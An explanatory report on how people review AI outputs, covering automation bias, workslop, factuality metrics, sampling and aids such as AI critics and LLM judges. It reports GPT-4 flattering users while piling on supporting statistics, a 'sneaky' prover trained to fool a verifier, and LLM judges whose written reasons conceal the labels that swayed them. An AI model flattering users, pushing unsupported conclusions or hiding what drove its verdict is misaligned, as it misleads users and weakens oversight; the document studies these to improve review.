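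Si and colleagues' fact-checkers had a similar problem. The ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. When some evidence was missing, ChatGPT and the people who relied on the same passages were right less often (ChatGPT's accuracy was 67.6%, against 80.4% when the evidence was complete).

The explanations that accompany an AI system's recommendations also come from the system. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

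A reviewer who asks a model to justify its answer gets more evidence from the same source. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study that logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who were using GPT-4 to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands. When they questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics in favour of it. When they questioned it further, it apologised and flattered them but kept the same conclusion. Walsh doesn't say how many people changed their minds as a result, and newer models may respond differently. The researchers advise checking facts outside the chat.

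### Omissions

Careful reviewers can miss an omission because nothing on the page points to it. Even if every sentence in a sales summary is true, its recommendation can be wrong because the summary leaves out returns.

A larger experiment at BCG, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, included a task with this trap. Of the 758 consultants, 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed how the figures should be interpreted. The researchers and BCG chose the task because GPT-4, given all this material, would reach the wrong conclusion without human guidance.

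| Group | Recommended the right brand | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and instruction in using it | 60.0% | 26 minutes |

Most consultants who worked without GPT-4 found the details in the interviews. The consultants had degrees from top universities and were working on the kind of case their firm uses to select staff, but using GPT-4 still made them less accurate. The GPT-4 group that received instruction did worst, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

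Graders then scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing the right answer. On a ten-point scale, wrong recommendations written with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones written without it. They averaged roughly 7, while right recommendations written without AI averaged 6.0. A manager who judged by reading them would therefore tend to prefer the wrong recommendations written with AI to the right ones written without it.

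GPT-4 may sometimes have mentioned the interviews but misjudged their importance, so the experiment doesn't test omissions alone. It also used a single task, designed so that a 2023 model would fail it. The experiment shows that skilled people can fail to notice an important omission, but it provides little evidence about how often current models make one.

### Too many outputs

One person can check a single summary by redoing it, but if forty arrive each week, she has to choose which to check and perhaps which to read.

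In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

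| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra work went to quick approvals and automated reviewers. A reviewer who approved without comment may still have studied the code and found nothing wrong.

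Pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments. The extra time includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading. He et al. also did not count the defects that reviewers missed.

They looked instead at the merge rate, which is the share of pull requests the company accepts, and the revert rate, which is how often accepted changes are later undone. Both stayed about the same or improved slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because people would have had to undo a large amount of obviously broken code.

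A high merge rate and a falling share of reverts are weak evidence that reviewers were still catching errors. The merge rate can stay high because reviewers approve more easily. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, so a fallback that shows customers out-of-date instructions could stay in place for months. Growth in the number of pull requests can also hide a rise in reverts. At April 2026 usage levels, the researchers estimate that developers were making 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth even though their number rose.

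He and colleagues found no increase in follow-up bug fixes either, but they counted only fixes by the same author in the same repository within two weeks. They acknowledge that all these measures miss defects, incidents and later maintenance problems.

Other studies differ on whether code written with AI gets less human review. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that a second person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights the contributors, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without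 any explicit review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from humans, even though projects merged them faster.

### Errors that are rare

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may stop checking if she rarely finds an error. Suppose one claim in a hundred is wrong, errors are independent, and she checks five claims in each report. After twenty reports she has checked a hundred claims, and there is a 37% chance that all of them were right. If they were, she might reasonably conclude that the checks are a waste of time. But if each report has forty claims, about a third of the reports contain at least one error.

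Repeatedly finding no errors can make a reviewer less attentive as well as less willing to check. The experiments with faulty advice don't measure this effect because their errors were common. The trial in Pakistan altered three of the six cases, Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, and ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims in Si and colleagues' study. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish trust, but they had no comparison group without them. A realistic test would be expensive because each reviewer would need to judge hundreds of outputs to encounter a handful of errors.

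The existing trials may understate the problem for reliable models, because participants who see an error in every second case have a chance to become suspicious, while someone whose model has been right for three months has had no errors to warn them.

### No penalty for approving

Suppose a half-hour check has a 5% chance of catching an error that would cost the company €5,000. The check is worth €250 to the company on average. If nobody traces errors back to the reviewer, she gains nothing from the check, loses half an hour, and may annoy a colleague by delaying the work.

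The company that He and colleagues studied had a target for merged pull requests, so approving a colleague's pull request helped them reach it and objecting delayed them. This may have contributed to the growth in quick approvals, but the workload was also growing, and the data can't separate the two effects.

Personal stakes don't seem to be enough for reviewers to catch errors when they lack information. The BCG consultants' results could affect their bonuses, because the firm reported the top 20% to their supervisors and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counted towards bonuses. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts. People in both experiments still accepted many wrong outputs. Neither experiment varied the stakes, though, so the stakes may still have prevented some mistakes.

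A penalty for approving bad work could also lead reviewers to reject good work, particularly if they face no penalty for doing so. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of 600 unmerged agent-written pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* In 38% of them, no person had meaningfully engaged with the code before the pull request closed, so some good code may have gone unmerged.

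### What reading more carefully can repair

Reading more carefully helps when the error is visible in the text and the reviewer knows enough to recognise it. She can notice that a report says sales "fell" from 400 to 500, or that an explanation contradicts its own verdict. An expert can notice more because she also compares the text with what she already knows.

Reviewers are less careful when they lack time, have too many outputs to review or are indifferent to errors. A company can partly fix this by giving them more hours, fewer outputs or a reason to object. But extra hours help most if reviewers spend them on checking. The fact-checkers who saw only an explanation would have gained little from rereading it.

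For the other conditions, the reviewer needs information from outside the output. If she lacks expertise, she can ask someone who has it. If the system chose the evidence, she needs a source it didn't choose, such as the regulator's enquiry desk. To find an omission, she needs the original material or her own list of what the answer should cover. When errors are rare, she is unlikely to stay alert just by resolving to, but she can check a fixed number of claims in every report, whether or not anything looks wrong.

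Software projects already learn about many faults from automated checks rather than from reading the code. In Ehsani and colleagues' sample, 99 pull requests failed because their changes broke automated builds or tests. Another 34 failed because the code was incorrect or incomplete, which human reviewers often pointed out. These figures don't include faulty code that projects accepted, so they can't show what share of faults automated checks or reviewers catch.

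There is also some direct evidence that outside information helps people review AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each piece of advice, a rating based on the judgements of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

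## Telling substance from padding

Outside checks take time, so a reviewer has to decide which sentences are worth checking. She can skip the padding if she can recognise it.

### Cutting a passage to see what changes

A reviewer can test whether a passage is padding by asking whether a competent reader would believe or do anything different if it were removed.

Suppose a manager who is launching a blood-pressure monitor reads in a report that "regulatory approval is an important step on the way to market". She already knows this, so cutting the sentence changes nothing. If the report says that the regulator accepts no applications in August, cutting that sentence could delay her launch by a month. She should cut passages one at a time, because if the report mentions this twice, she can cut either sentence but not both.

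The word "competent" matters because padding changes some readers' minds. Evaluators in a study by Goldberg and colleagues rated a review higher when it contained useless text, so cutting that text would have changed their opinion. It was still padding because it gave them no good reason to rate the review higher. Polling readers therefore can't settle whether a passage is padding. It helps more to ask a reader what the passage would lead her to believe or do differently, and which of its words justify the change.

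Repetition can be harder to judge. The monitor's manual might warn on its first page against putting the cuff on an arm with a drip, and repeat the warning beside the instructions for fitting the cuff. Someone who remembered the first page wouldn't need the repeat, but people often open a manual at the page they need, and without the second warning some of them would use the wrong arm. The second warning isn't padding, though a third copy two lines further down would be. The test has to allow for competent readers skipping and forgetting things.

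A reviewer can't tell whether background is substance or padding until she knows who the text is for. The sentence "systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers" is padding for a cardiologist but substance for a new employee in marketing.

A null result can look like padding because it reports no effect. Suppose a report tells a manager that free delivery made no difference to sales in a trial. Without that sentence, the manager might pay for free delivery all year. The sentence is much less useful if the trial lasted only two days, since a trial that short could easily miss a real effect.

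Suppose a manager has just read that the regulator has every document and has confirmed the date. A reassuring summary at the bottom of the page, such as "the application is on track", is then padding, because she learns nothing new from it even if it is true. The same summary would be useful at the top of the page for a director who will read no further.

### Padding, errors and slop

An error that affects the decision is not padding. If the report wrongly says that approval takes three months, cutting that sentence improves the manager's plans. Padding can be entirely true, and it mainly wastes her time.

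People often call padded AI text "slop", but the word covers more than padding. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) say that slop has no sharp boundary. They suggest that most of it has superficial competence (it seems skilled but lacks substance), takes vastly less effort to make than it would without AI, and can be mass-produced.

A reviewer can look for superficial competence in the text, but the other two features depend on how someone made it. In principle, two memos could be identical word for word, padding included, and only the one that came from a ten-second prompt would be typical AI slop.

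Kommers and colleagues also defend slop as worth studying. They argue that people want more specialised content than human authors can supply, and that critics once dismissed popular art, such as Norman Rockwell's, that now has a museum. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) reports the objection that this defence overlooks hidden social harms, privacy concerns and damage to creative communities. The defence works best for entertainment. Kommers and colleagues do mention that office employees can generate documents they don't believe matter, but this helps the sender, not a reader who has to act on the document.

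"Workslop" is slop that people send one another at work. It looks finished but does little to advance the task, so the recipient has to redo it or ask for a better version.

### How well people agree on slop

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tested whether careful readers agree on which texts are slop, as they should if slop were a clear property of a text. They first asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology and philosophy to define the term. Nine mentioned relevance, seven factual accuracy and seven repetition. The researchers grouped the answers into seven kinds of problem.

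Three professional copy-editors then read news articles, some written by people, and AI answers to search queries. They first judged whether each text was slop, then highlighted and labelled the problem passages. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so the researchers could compare their judgments.

Depending on the pair of editors, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with the other's. These figures include overlap that would occur by chance.

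The editors did not agree on which articles were slop. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Another measure, Gwet's AC₁, was also low (0.07 to 0.21). Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa looks poor when a label is rare, but the editors called 36% of the articles slop.

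The labels for particular problems did better on AC₁:

| Problem | What it covers | AC₁ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False or invented statements | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Bias | One-sided or unsuitably subjective wording | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Density | Little content for the length | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | Poor organisation or sentence structure | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Relevance | Content that doesn't fit the task | 0.24 | 0.17 |
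| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Structure | Repetition and stock patterns | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Shaib and colleagues consider the first four labels dependable based on AC₁, which they prefer because the editors used the labels at different rates. But no label has a kappa above 0.18, so their conclusion about the labels depends heavily on the choice of agreement measure.

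Padding mostly shows up as low density and low relevance. Relevance was the label most strongly associated with a verdict of slop, but the editors often disagreed about it. That makes sense if relevance depends on the reader, as with the note on systolic pressure. The editors weren't using the text to make a decision, so they could only imagine what a reader might want. People who shared a specific task might agree more, but the study didn't test that.

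### The workslop survey

The best-known figures on workslop come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, which BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab ran in August and September 2025. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes BetterUp as a leadership coaching platform. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% of respondents had received workslop in the past month and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, and that each incident took up 1 hour and 56 minutes of their time. BetterUp puts the loss at $186 a month for each affected employee, or $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

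The company's accounts differ. Another page on its site, *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, gives 1,004 respondents in the text but 1,150 in a graphic. It gives a time of 1 hour 51 minutes per incident and describes the $186 as a cost per employee, which would come to $22 million a year. The $9 million figure is right only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop (4,000 × $186 × 12 = $8.9 million).

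All the figures are self-reports. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) quotes the survey question, which asked about work "that you believe is AI-generated" and that looks complete but is unhelpful, poor or seemingly low-effort. The survey therefore counts suspected AI use, and people are bad at telling AI text from human text. The question also suggested that such work might be "overly long, hard to read, fancy", which invited respondents to judge by surface cues.

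Collins objects mainly that the survey has no comparison. People sent each other poor documents long before AI, and the survey didn't cover how much time good AI-generated work had saved. BetterUp says that dealing with workslop took about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work. If the sender would otherwise have done it properly, the organisation lost only those 20 minutes, plus whatever time the sender spent on the prompt. On that basis, the $9 million cost falls to about $1.6 million.

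BetterUp has a commercial interest in the result. The company says on its page that the cure is trust and mindset, neither of which "comes from a better AI tool", and then advertises its coaching platform. BetterUp's *Workslop* reports that later rounds had reached nearly 2,300 workers in the US, Canada and the UK by March 2026, and that 44% of the Canadians said they had received workslop. These are also self-reports. The survey is reasonable evidence that many office workers believe they receive such work, but very weak evidence about its cost. Even so, The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) still repeated the $9 million figure in June 2026.

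### Counting supported claims

People agree much more about single facts than about whole texts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (*FActScore*, 2023) had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, "approval takes five months and costs €2,000" contains two. Other annotators then marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts.

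The score is a simple share:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{number of supported facts}}{\text{number of all facts in the text}}$$

Splitting sentences into individual facts matters because a sentence can be partly right. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The work is slow and cost $4 per biography, even though the biographies averaged only 110 to 155 words.

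Later methods distinguish more kinds of failure. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests AI-written investment reports, gives separate rates for claims that a checker could verify, claims it couldn't, and claims missing from their cited sources. A claim missing from its cited source may still be true, so a reviewer might keep it and look for a better source.

FActScore ignores length, and a text with a single correct fact scores 100%. A measure that penalises padding would be the number of claims per 100 words:

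$$D = 100 \times \frac{S}{W}$$

Here $S$ is the number of different claims that are both supported and relevant, and $W$ is the number of words. Min and colleagues report averages that allow a rough calculation for their three systems, though they didn't remove repeated facts.

| System, 2023 | FActScore | Words per biography | Supported, relevant facts per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 111 | 10 |
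| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 155 | 13 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 151 | 19 |

An author can raise $D$ without improving the text, most easily by writing very little. "The monitor needs approval" makes one claim in four words, so it scores 25 per 100 words, while an excellent 200-word answer with 15 supported claims scores 7.5. Deleting useful explanations and caveats also raises the score.

A text can also score well on factual precision by stating what everyone knows. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements could reach a precision of over 80% without conveying substantial knowledge. For example, a biography of Joe Biden that only said ten times that he is human would get a perfect score.

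Their remedy is to remove claims that follow from other claims and weight the rest by how surprising they are. The weight is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability of the claim given only obvious facts, such as that the subject is a person. A claim with a probability of 95% gets a weight of 0.05, and one at 1% gets 4.6. But a surprising claim may not matter to the reader. The year the regulator moved offices might be hard to guess, but the manager has no use for it.

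Models can also learn to pad their answers during training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding accuracy alone leads to shorter, less detailed answers, but that rewarding detail as well led to irrelevant material. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

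Chen and colleagues therefore combined three rewards:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims, so the first term rewards accuracy. The second rewards detail, but each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. Going from one to three adds as much as going from 49 to 99. $B$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the model before this training, and 0 otherwise. This is meant to catch irrelevant answers. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights.

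On six sets of questions, training with this reward lowered the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points on average and raised the number of supported ones by 23%. The researchers measured both with a slower version of the automatic checker that supplied the reward, so some of the gain may be specific to that checker.

### A 150-word recommendation, sentence by sentence

Suppose the manager asks an AI system whether to extend the monitor's two-year warranty and gets this invented answer, with numbers added to the sentences:

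> **Recommendation**
>
> (1) We recommend extending the monitor's warranty from two years to three, because the extra sales will outweigh the cost.
>
> **Analysis**
>
> (2) A strong warranty is one of the most powerful ways to build customer trust. (3) In a recent survey, 62% of buyers said that the length of the warranty influenced their choice of monitor.* (4) In other words, many buyers consider the warranty before they decide. (5) Your repair records show that 3% of monitors broke down in their third year. (6) Each replacement costs €30, so the longer warranty would cost about €0.90 per monitor sold.
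>
> **Risks and limitations**
>
> (7) The repair records include only monitors that customers sent back. (8) Actual results may vary, and market conditions can change quickly.
>
> **Conclusion**
>
> (9) A three-year warranty would therefore build trust and bring in more than it costs. (10) Careful planning and regular review will be essential to long-term success.
>
> **Reference**
>
> \*Home Health Buyers 2025, page 14.

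| Sentence | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkable claim | It compares extra sales with cost |
| 2 | Generality | It would fit any product |
| 3 | Checkable claim | It gives a figure and a source |
| 4 | Restatement | It repeats sentence 3 without the figure |
| 5 | Checkable claim | The manager has the repair records |
| 6 | Checkable claim | It gives a price and a calculation |
| 7 | Checkable claim | It says what the records leave out |
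| 8 | Generality | It would fit any forecast |
| 9 | Restatement | It repeats sentences 1 and 2 |
| 10 | Generality | It would fit any plan |

The manager can cut sentences 2, 4, 8, 9 and 10 without losing anything. That removes 60 of the 150 words and leaves five sentences to check.

She finds on page 14 of the survey that the 62% were buyers of massage chairs, so sentence 3 has no support. The records do show 3% for the third year, and the company does pay €30 for a replacement. Three per cent of €30 is €0.90, so the multiplication in sentence 6 is right.

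Sentence 7 is also true, and it undermines sentence 6. The current warranty ends after two years, so customers whose monitors broke in the third year would have had to pay for a repair. Many probably threw the monitor away instead, so those failures were never recorded. If 9% actually broke down, the longer warranty would cost €2.70 per monitor.

That leaves sentence 1, which says there will be extra sales, but there is no estimate of them in the text. If the company earns €10 on each monitor, sales would have to rise by about 10% to cover a cost of €0.90 per monitor, or by about 37% to cover €2.70.

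The remaining text is 21 words long: "A three-year warranty would probably cost more than €0.90 per monitor. No evidence shows how many extra monitors it would sell." The recommendation is gone because the text never supported it.

Cutting the padding did not reveal that the recommendation was unsupported, though it left the manager more time to find out. By the formula above, the original has three supported, relevant claims (the 3% in the records, the €30, and the gap in the records), or 2 per 100 words. Without the five useless sentences, it has 3.3 per 100 words, but the recommendation is still unsupported.

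### Turning cues into questions

A reviewer can use a surface cue as a prompt to check something instead of counting it in the text's favour.

| Cue | Question | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A section headed "Verification" | What result does this section report? | Find a named test and its outcome, then repeat the test. If there is no outcome, treat the work as unchecked |
| A caveat | Which claim does this caveat limit? | Redo the calculation as if the caveat mattered, as with 9% in place of 3% |
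| A reference | Does this source say so? | Open the page, find the figure, and see who or what it describes |
| Error handling in code | What happens when this step is made to fail? | Disconnect the test database, place an order, and look at the price |
| A long section | What would I do differently without it? | Cut it from a copy and compare the advice |

The output can fail each of these checks. Sentence 8 fails the caveat question because it is only a general disclaimer. Sentence 7 passes, although it is under the same heading and looks equally cautious.

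### What should be there but isn't

The manager can't find omissions with the deletion test or these questions. She needs her own list of what the text should cover, preferably written before she reads it. For the warranty, she might ask what it would cost, how many more monitors it would sell, what competitors offer, and whether it would apply to monitors already sold. The recommendation gives evidence only on the cost.

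*DR³-Eval* (2026), a test for AI research reports, scores coverage separately from accuracy for this reason. A language model drafts a checklist of what the report should contain, and people verify it. The coverage score is the share of checklist items the report satisfies, and the accuracy score is the share of its claims that their sources support. The warranty recommendation would get 25% for coverage if the manager's four questions were the checklist, even if every sentence in it were true. A checklist reveals only the omissions its author thought to check for, so the manager should ask a colleague in sales to add to hers.

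Sometimes the necessary material is present but the rest of the text doesn't use it. *Science or Slop?* (2026) treats these missing connections as a defining mark of slop in AI-written scientific papers. One of its measures counts the sections and labelled items that no other section refers to. A reviewer can look for the same fault in a business report. In the warranty text, the conclusion repeats that the warranty would bring in more than it costs, without addressing the caveat in sentence 7.

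### How many errors a sample can miss

The warranty text has only five sentences to check, but *DeepFact* (2026) found that a single AI research report can contain hundreds of verifiable statements, and that a difficult one can take hours to resolve. A reviewer of such a report has to check a sample of the statements.

If a share $p$ of the claims is wrong and she checks $n$ claims at random, the chance that she finds no error is

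$$(1-p)^n$$

If 10% of the claims are wrong and a reader checks five at random, she has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding no errors.

| Share of claims that are wrong | 5 checks find nothing | 10 checks | 20 checks | 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

The formula assumes a long report. If a report has 40 claims and 4 are wrong, five checks will miss all the errors 57% of the time, which is only slightly better than in a long report. In a long report where 10% of the claims are wrong, she would need 29 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

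A reader who checks five claims in a report and finds no errors learns little about the rest. Even if 45% of the claims were wrong, she would have a 5% chance of finding all five correct. She would learn much more from finding an error, because five checks would be unlikely to turn one up in a report with few errors.

A random sample also gives every claim equal weight. If the manager checks five of 40 claims at random, she has only a 12.5% chance of checking the one her decision depends on. She should check that claim first and use any remaining time for random checks. Some of those should fall near the end of the text, because Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were wrong more often, at least with the systems of 2023.

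*DeepResearchEval* (2026) instructs its automated checker to skip most sentences and focus on core statements, especially those with numbers, dates, places or people. This is a sensible rule for finding claims that are easy to check, but the key claim may not be among them. In the warranty text, the rule would direct the manager to the 62%, the 3% and the €30, and she could miss sentence 1, which promises extra sales without giving a figure for them.

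## Aids to reviewers and automated judges

When a reviewer can check only a few claims, some aids only direct her attention, while others give her information that isn't in the output. Suppose the manager is reviewing the advice to extend the monitor's warranty. A reminder to check survey figures draws her attention to the 62%, but she still has to find the survey. A note that page 14 is about massage chairs gives her a fact that the advice doesn't contain, as long as the note is right.

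### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which make people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar.

One group had no AI. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence level when it was low. Of the three forcing groups, one decided first and could then revise their choice, one waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one had to click a button to see it.

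The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions where they would have done better alone. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that lets its staff choose their review tool may end up with a less effective one.

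Answering before seeing the AI's output directs a reviewer's attention and, if she knows something about the question, also gives her information that the output doesn't contain. This may be why the dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, who answered first, often kept a right answer when the AI's was wrong. A 30-second wait adds nothing unless the reviewer uses it to work out her own answer.

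Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also describes five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most studies of overreliance have used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. People can easily choose an ingredient before seeing the AI's choice, but the manager can't write her own market report before reading the AI's. She could first write down her estimate of the approval time, or the questions the report should answer, but the meal experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

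Checklists are another forcing function. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which such devices improved diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about common mistakes in reasoning. But a clinician using a checklist can go back to the patient for new information, while a reviewer checking whether a report has a section on risks only goes back to the report itself.

### Critiques written by AI

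An AI-written critique can point out a fault that the reviewer would not have thought of. An early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows it reviewing a program, written by ChatGPT, that should open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's path started with that name, and CriticGPT warned that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer can quickly confirm this by trying a path such as "/safedir-private/passwords".

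To train the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could check whether a critique had found it instead of relying on how thorough it sounded. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the critic to score well on it.

For comparison, other contractors wrote critiques without AI. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per task. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On errors ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. That figure is weaker evidence because raters may have liked the style and the test used errors a person had already noticed.

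CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques were more likely to include them. The researchers could adjust the balance between missed problems and false ones by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest total score, which was the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produced critiques that covered more real problems but also more false ones.

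Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft critique often deleted comments and less often added their own. Together, a contractor and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, reported fewer false ones, and wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. However, the researchers had contractors rate the critiques without telling them who had written each one. They did not measure whether reviewers then accepted fewer faulty programs.

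Reviewers lose time checking false problems. At its standard setting, CriticGPT commented on about four passages. If one comment in four is right and each takes three minutes to check (both figures are made up), the reviewer spends 12 minutes and finds one real bug. That is much less than 50 minutes, but she will still miss any bug the critic missed.

Newer AI critics can raise far fewer false alarms. Most of the AI findings in the curl project's 2026 batch were real faults, though few were vulnerabilities. There is also some evidence that a second opinion from AI improves people's decisions. Physicians diagnosed better when they saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and other models' ratings of its advice.

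### Answers trained to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with a training game that repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the "helpful" prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
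3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that fool the verifier.

The verifier then trains on the new solutions, which makes it harder to fool. Researchers hope that whatever helps a small model follow a solution will also help a person.

As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The method therefore helps people check a model trained to be right. But it also produces a model whose wrong answers are harder to catch, and readers can't tell from a clear solution alone which of the two wrote it.

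This aid brings in no outside information. It makes checking easier, and in the five studies, explanations reduced overreliance when checking was easier. But the verifier needs solutions that developers already know to be right or wrong, and few parts of a market report have a known answer.

### Links and automatic source checks

Links let a reviewer bring in outside information herself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 question-answering study by Kim and colleagues. In that study, when answers listed sources, people overrelied less on the answers and were more confident in their own. Voters on Search Arena seemed to reward irrelevant citations, so links probably help only when people have a reason to open them.

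Software can open the links instead. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a checker that splits an AI-written research report into claims, finds the source for each and compares the two. It also handles sentences without a citation. If a report cites a source for "solar cells reached 45% efficiency" and the next sentence explains why without citing anything, the checker looks for the explanation in the same source.

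The checker scored 87 out of 100 against experts' labels on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Checking a thousand claims cost about $0.95, so a company could check every cited claim in every report. But the checker uses only the sources that the report cites, so it can't detect that a source is out of date or that the report leaves out a competitor.

### Judges that respond to false labels

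A company could also let an LLM judge decide which reports are good. The judge usually gives a reason for its verdict, and a manager might read the reasons to check that they make sense.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether such reasons reveal what influenced the verdict. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, each pair followed by invented labels such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." They then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

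| Judge and texts | Labels on first and second text | First text chosen | First text chosen after swapping labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 2025, 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, factual answers | Expert, unknown | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, stories | Human, AI | 78% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | 2025, 1950 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | Human, AI | 83% | 61% |

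In the first row, at least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed. More may have changed, since verdicts that moved in opposite directions cancel out. The judges' written reasons cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

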